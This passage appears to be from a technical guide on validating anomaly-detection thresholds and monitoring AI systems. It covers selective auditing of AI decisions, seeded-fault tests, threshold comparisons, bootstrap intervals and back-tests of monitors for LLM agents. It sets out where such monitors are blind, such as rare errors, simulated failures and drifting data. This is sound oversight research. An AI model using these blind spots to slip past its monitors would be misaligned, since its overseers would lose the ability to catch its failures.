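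The gain was usually smaller. On credit-default data with 500 labels, the method was 1.4 times as efficient as random sampling. On breast-cancer data with 50 labels, weighting by the score alone was no better than random sampling, because the score predicted the classifier's errors poorly. Adding strata made it 1.65 times as efficient. An engineer who is unsure whether failures score high should therefore label a fair number of low-scoring cases.

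### Selective auditing

A one-off sample describes only the period it was drawn from. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes continuous checks that also adjust the threshold. The AI system gives each decision a confidence score between 0 and 1, with low scores marking suspicious decisions. An expert audits every decision that scores below the threshold and a random share γ of the rest, and corrects any errors.

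The method controls the expected number of unaudited errors divided by the expected number of all errors. If an AI system makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 decisions and 100 of those errors are not audited, this rate is 10 per cent, although only 0.1 per cent of decisions remain wrong. If every audited error counts as detected, the rate is one minus the detection rate.

Only errors found in audits move the threshold. With step size η and a target of 10 per cent, the rule is:

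- An error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.1η.
- An error found in a spot check raises it by η × (0.9 − γ)/γ.

With η = 0.01 and γ = 5 per cent, the first change is 0.001 and the second is 0.17. The second is so large because each error found in a spot check represents about 20 errors above the threshold, most of which nobody saw.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that the error rate differs from its target by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors. With these settings, the bound is 12 percentage points after 1,000 errors and 1.2 after 10,000. A site with 50 failures a day would need 200 days to reach 10,000. They acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare.

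The guarantee holds under drift and for any confidence score, but experts must audit more decisions when the score is poor. If the score carried no information, they would have to audit 90 per cent of decisions to let only 10 per cent of errors through. The method also assumes that an expert can recognise every error at the time of the audit. This is often impossible for a churn prediction, whose outcome may take weeks to appear.

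### Adding known failures

Sampling can find only failures that have already happened. To test the monitor on a new fault, the engineer can plant the fault in a copy of the log. For the shopping site, the engineer could take 50 old working batches, erase some of the visit counts and run the batches through the complete monitor. If 31 of the 50 raise an alert, the estimated detection rate for this fault is 62 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 48 to 74 per cent.

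The threshold must stay fixed during this test. Recomputing it from the seeded copy would instead test how well the method tolerates further contamination.

Planted failures may be easier to detect than real ones. In one part of *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a simulator writes the monitor's input signals directly, without running an AI agent. This gives the exact start time and type of each failure, which the real data lack. But the paper warns that such a test shows only whether the monitor finds the patterns built into the simulator, not whether real failures produce them. One simulated result relied on the assumption that a reviewer would catch 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flag 2 per cent of healthy cases, but this did not hold when the researchers measured a real reviewer.

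Corrupting real inputs avoids part of this problem because the signals then pass through the real system, but the engineer still has to guess what future faults will look like.

### Comparing methods and assumptions

Another check needs no labels. The engineer computes the threshold in several ways from the same log and looks at how much the results differ. The table shows the results for four versions of the running example, including the earlier heavy-tailed log, whose scores follow a t distribution.

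| Method | Clean, normal | Clean, heavy tail | 5% failures | 20% failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 16.0 | 16.0 | 19.4 | 25.4 |
| Median + 3 scaled MADs | 16.0 | 13.9 | 16.5 | 18.9 |
| Repeated truncation at 3 standard deviations | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 25.4 |
| Normal curve fitted to the middle | 16.1 | 13.7 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| 99.865th percentile | 16.0 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 24.9 |
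| Highest minus lowest | 0.2 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 9.3 |

The methods agree only on the clean, normal log. When their results differ by several points, the threshold depends mainly on an assumption the engineer has not tested, but the engineer cannot tell from the difference which assumption is wrong.

Only the records between the lowest and highest candidate thresholds are worth labelling, because the choice of method affects no others. In the log with 5 per cent failures, this range contains about 48 failures and one or two working records, while in the heavy-tailed log it contains about 23 records, all working. Checking ten of these records at random would distinguish the two cases.

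The engineer should also vary the assumed share of failures. In the running example with 5 per cent failures, removing the top 10 per cent of the log instead of the top 2 per cent lowered the threshold by 2.5 points.

Bootstrap intervals estimate how much each threshold depends on chance. A program draws 1,000 records from the log with replacement, computes the threshold, repeats this many times and reports the range of the middle 95 per cent of results. For the Gaussian limit of 19.4, the interval would run from about 18.5 to 20.2. It would exclude the correct value, 16, because every resampled log contains roughly the same share of failures as the original. A threshold can therefore have a narrow interval and still be wrong because of contamination.

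The interval is also too narrow if the program treats related records as independent. Boulanger had 435,307 test windows from 5,049 patients. Resampling whole patients instead of single windows made the AUROC intervals 3.6 to 3.9 times as wide. On the shopping site, the 50 failing batches all came from one format change, so the engineer should resample whole days or longer blocks.

### How thresholds held up on later data

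The best way to test a threshold is on a later period with known outcomes. *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* ran such a test on 29 datasets from four collections. For each one, the researchers trained four neural networks and an older method, Isolation Forest, on the first 70 per cent of the records. They chose the thresholds using a labelled part of those records, then ran each detector once on the remaining 30 per cent. An ideal detector would score 100, one that never raised an alert would score 0, and many false alarms would make the score negative.

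The neural networks scored between 48 and 63 on one application, whose data stayed stable. They scored between −3,235 and −8,292 on another, whose normal records moved steadily away from the training data. In one recording from the second application, a network raised alerts during real anomalies but still scored −159 because it flagged so many normal records. Isolation Forest scored 47 on the second application but 0 on the first.

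On data from IBM's live cloud service, no detector scored above zero. Across the benchmark, 23 sets contained anomalies in the test period, and in four of those none of the five detectors found any. Six other sets also gave zeros, correctly, because they contained no anomalies. Without labels, an engineer could not tell whether the detectors had missed anomalies or there were none to find. Even these tests were favourable, because the engineers of a new system may have no labelled failures to help them choose a threshold.

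A test should also measure how early the alerts come. *PrefixGuard* (2026) compared older monitors with its own, which warns of failures while an AI agent is still working. It set each older monitor's threshold from successful runs, aiming for 10 per cent false alarms, and then measured the actual false-alarm rate, detection rate and warning time on separate runs. On three benchmarks, one simple monitor detected every failure but gave very little warning.

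Liu (2026), in *ADE-PRF*, back-tested four alert thresholds for AI agents that his company monitored over 15 days. The monitor combines 20 signals into a health score from 0 to 100 and predicts how the score will change. In a sandbox with five planted faults, such as a memory leak, the predicted falls in the score were within 0.3 points of the actual ones. The results of the back-test on records from live use were much less favourable. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from Liu's counts, which are incomplete for the threshold of 3.

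| Alert threshold | Share of alerts that were correct | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 47.5% | 38% |
| 2 | 64% | 32% | 20% |
| 3 | 68% | 21% | – |
| 5 | 74% | 8.5% | 3.4% |

About 53 per cent of the cases in this back-test were real declines, so random alerts would have been correct about that often. At its most sensitive threshold, the monitor did only slightly better. Liu warns that the labels rely on hindsight, that information from the test period may have influenced the settings, and that neighbouring predictions are not independent. The preprint also describes 126,466 checked predictions, but the counts behind the table add up to about 19,500 for each threshold, and the preprint does not explain the difference.
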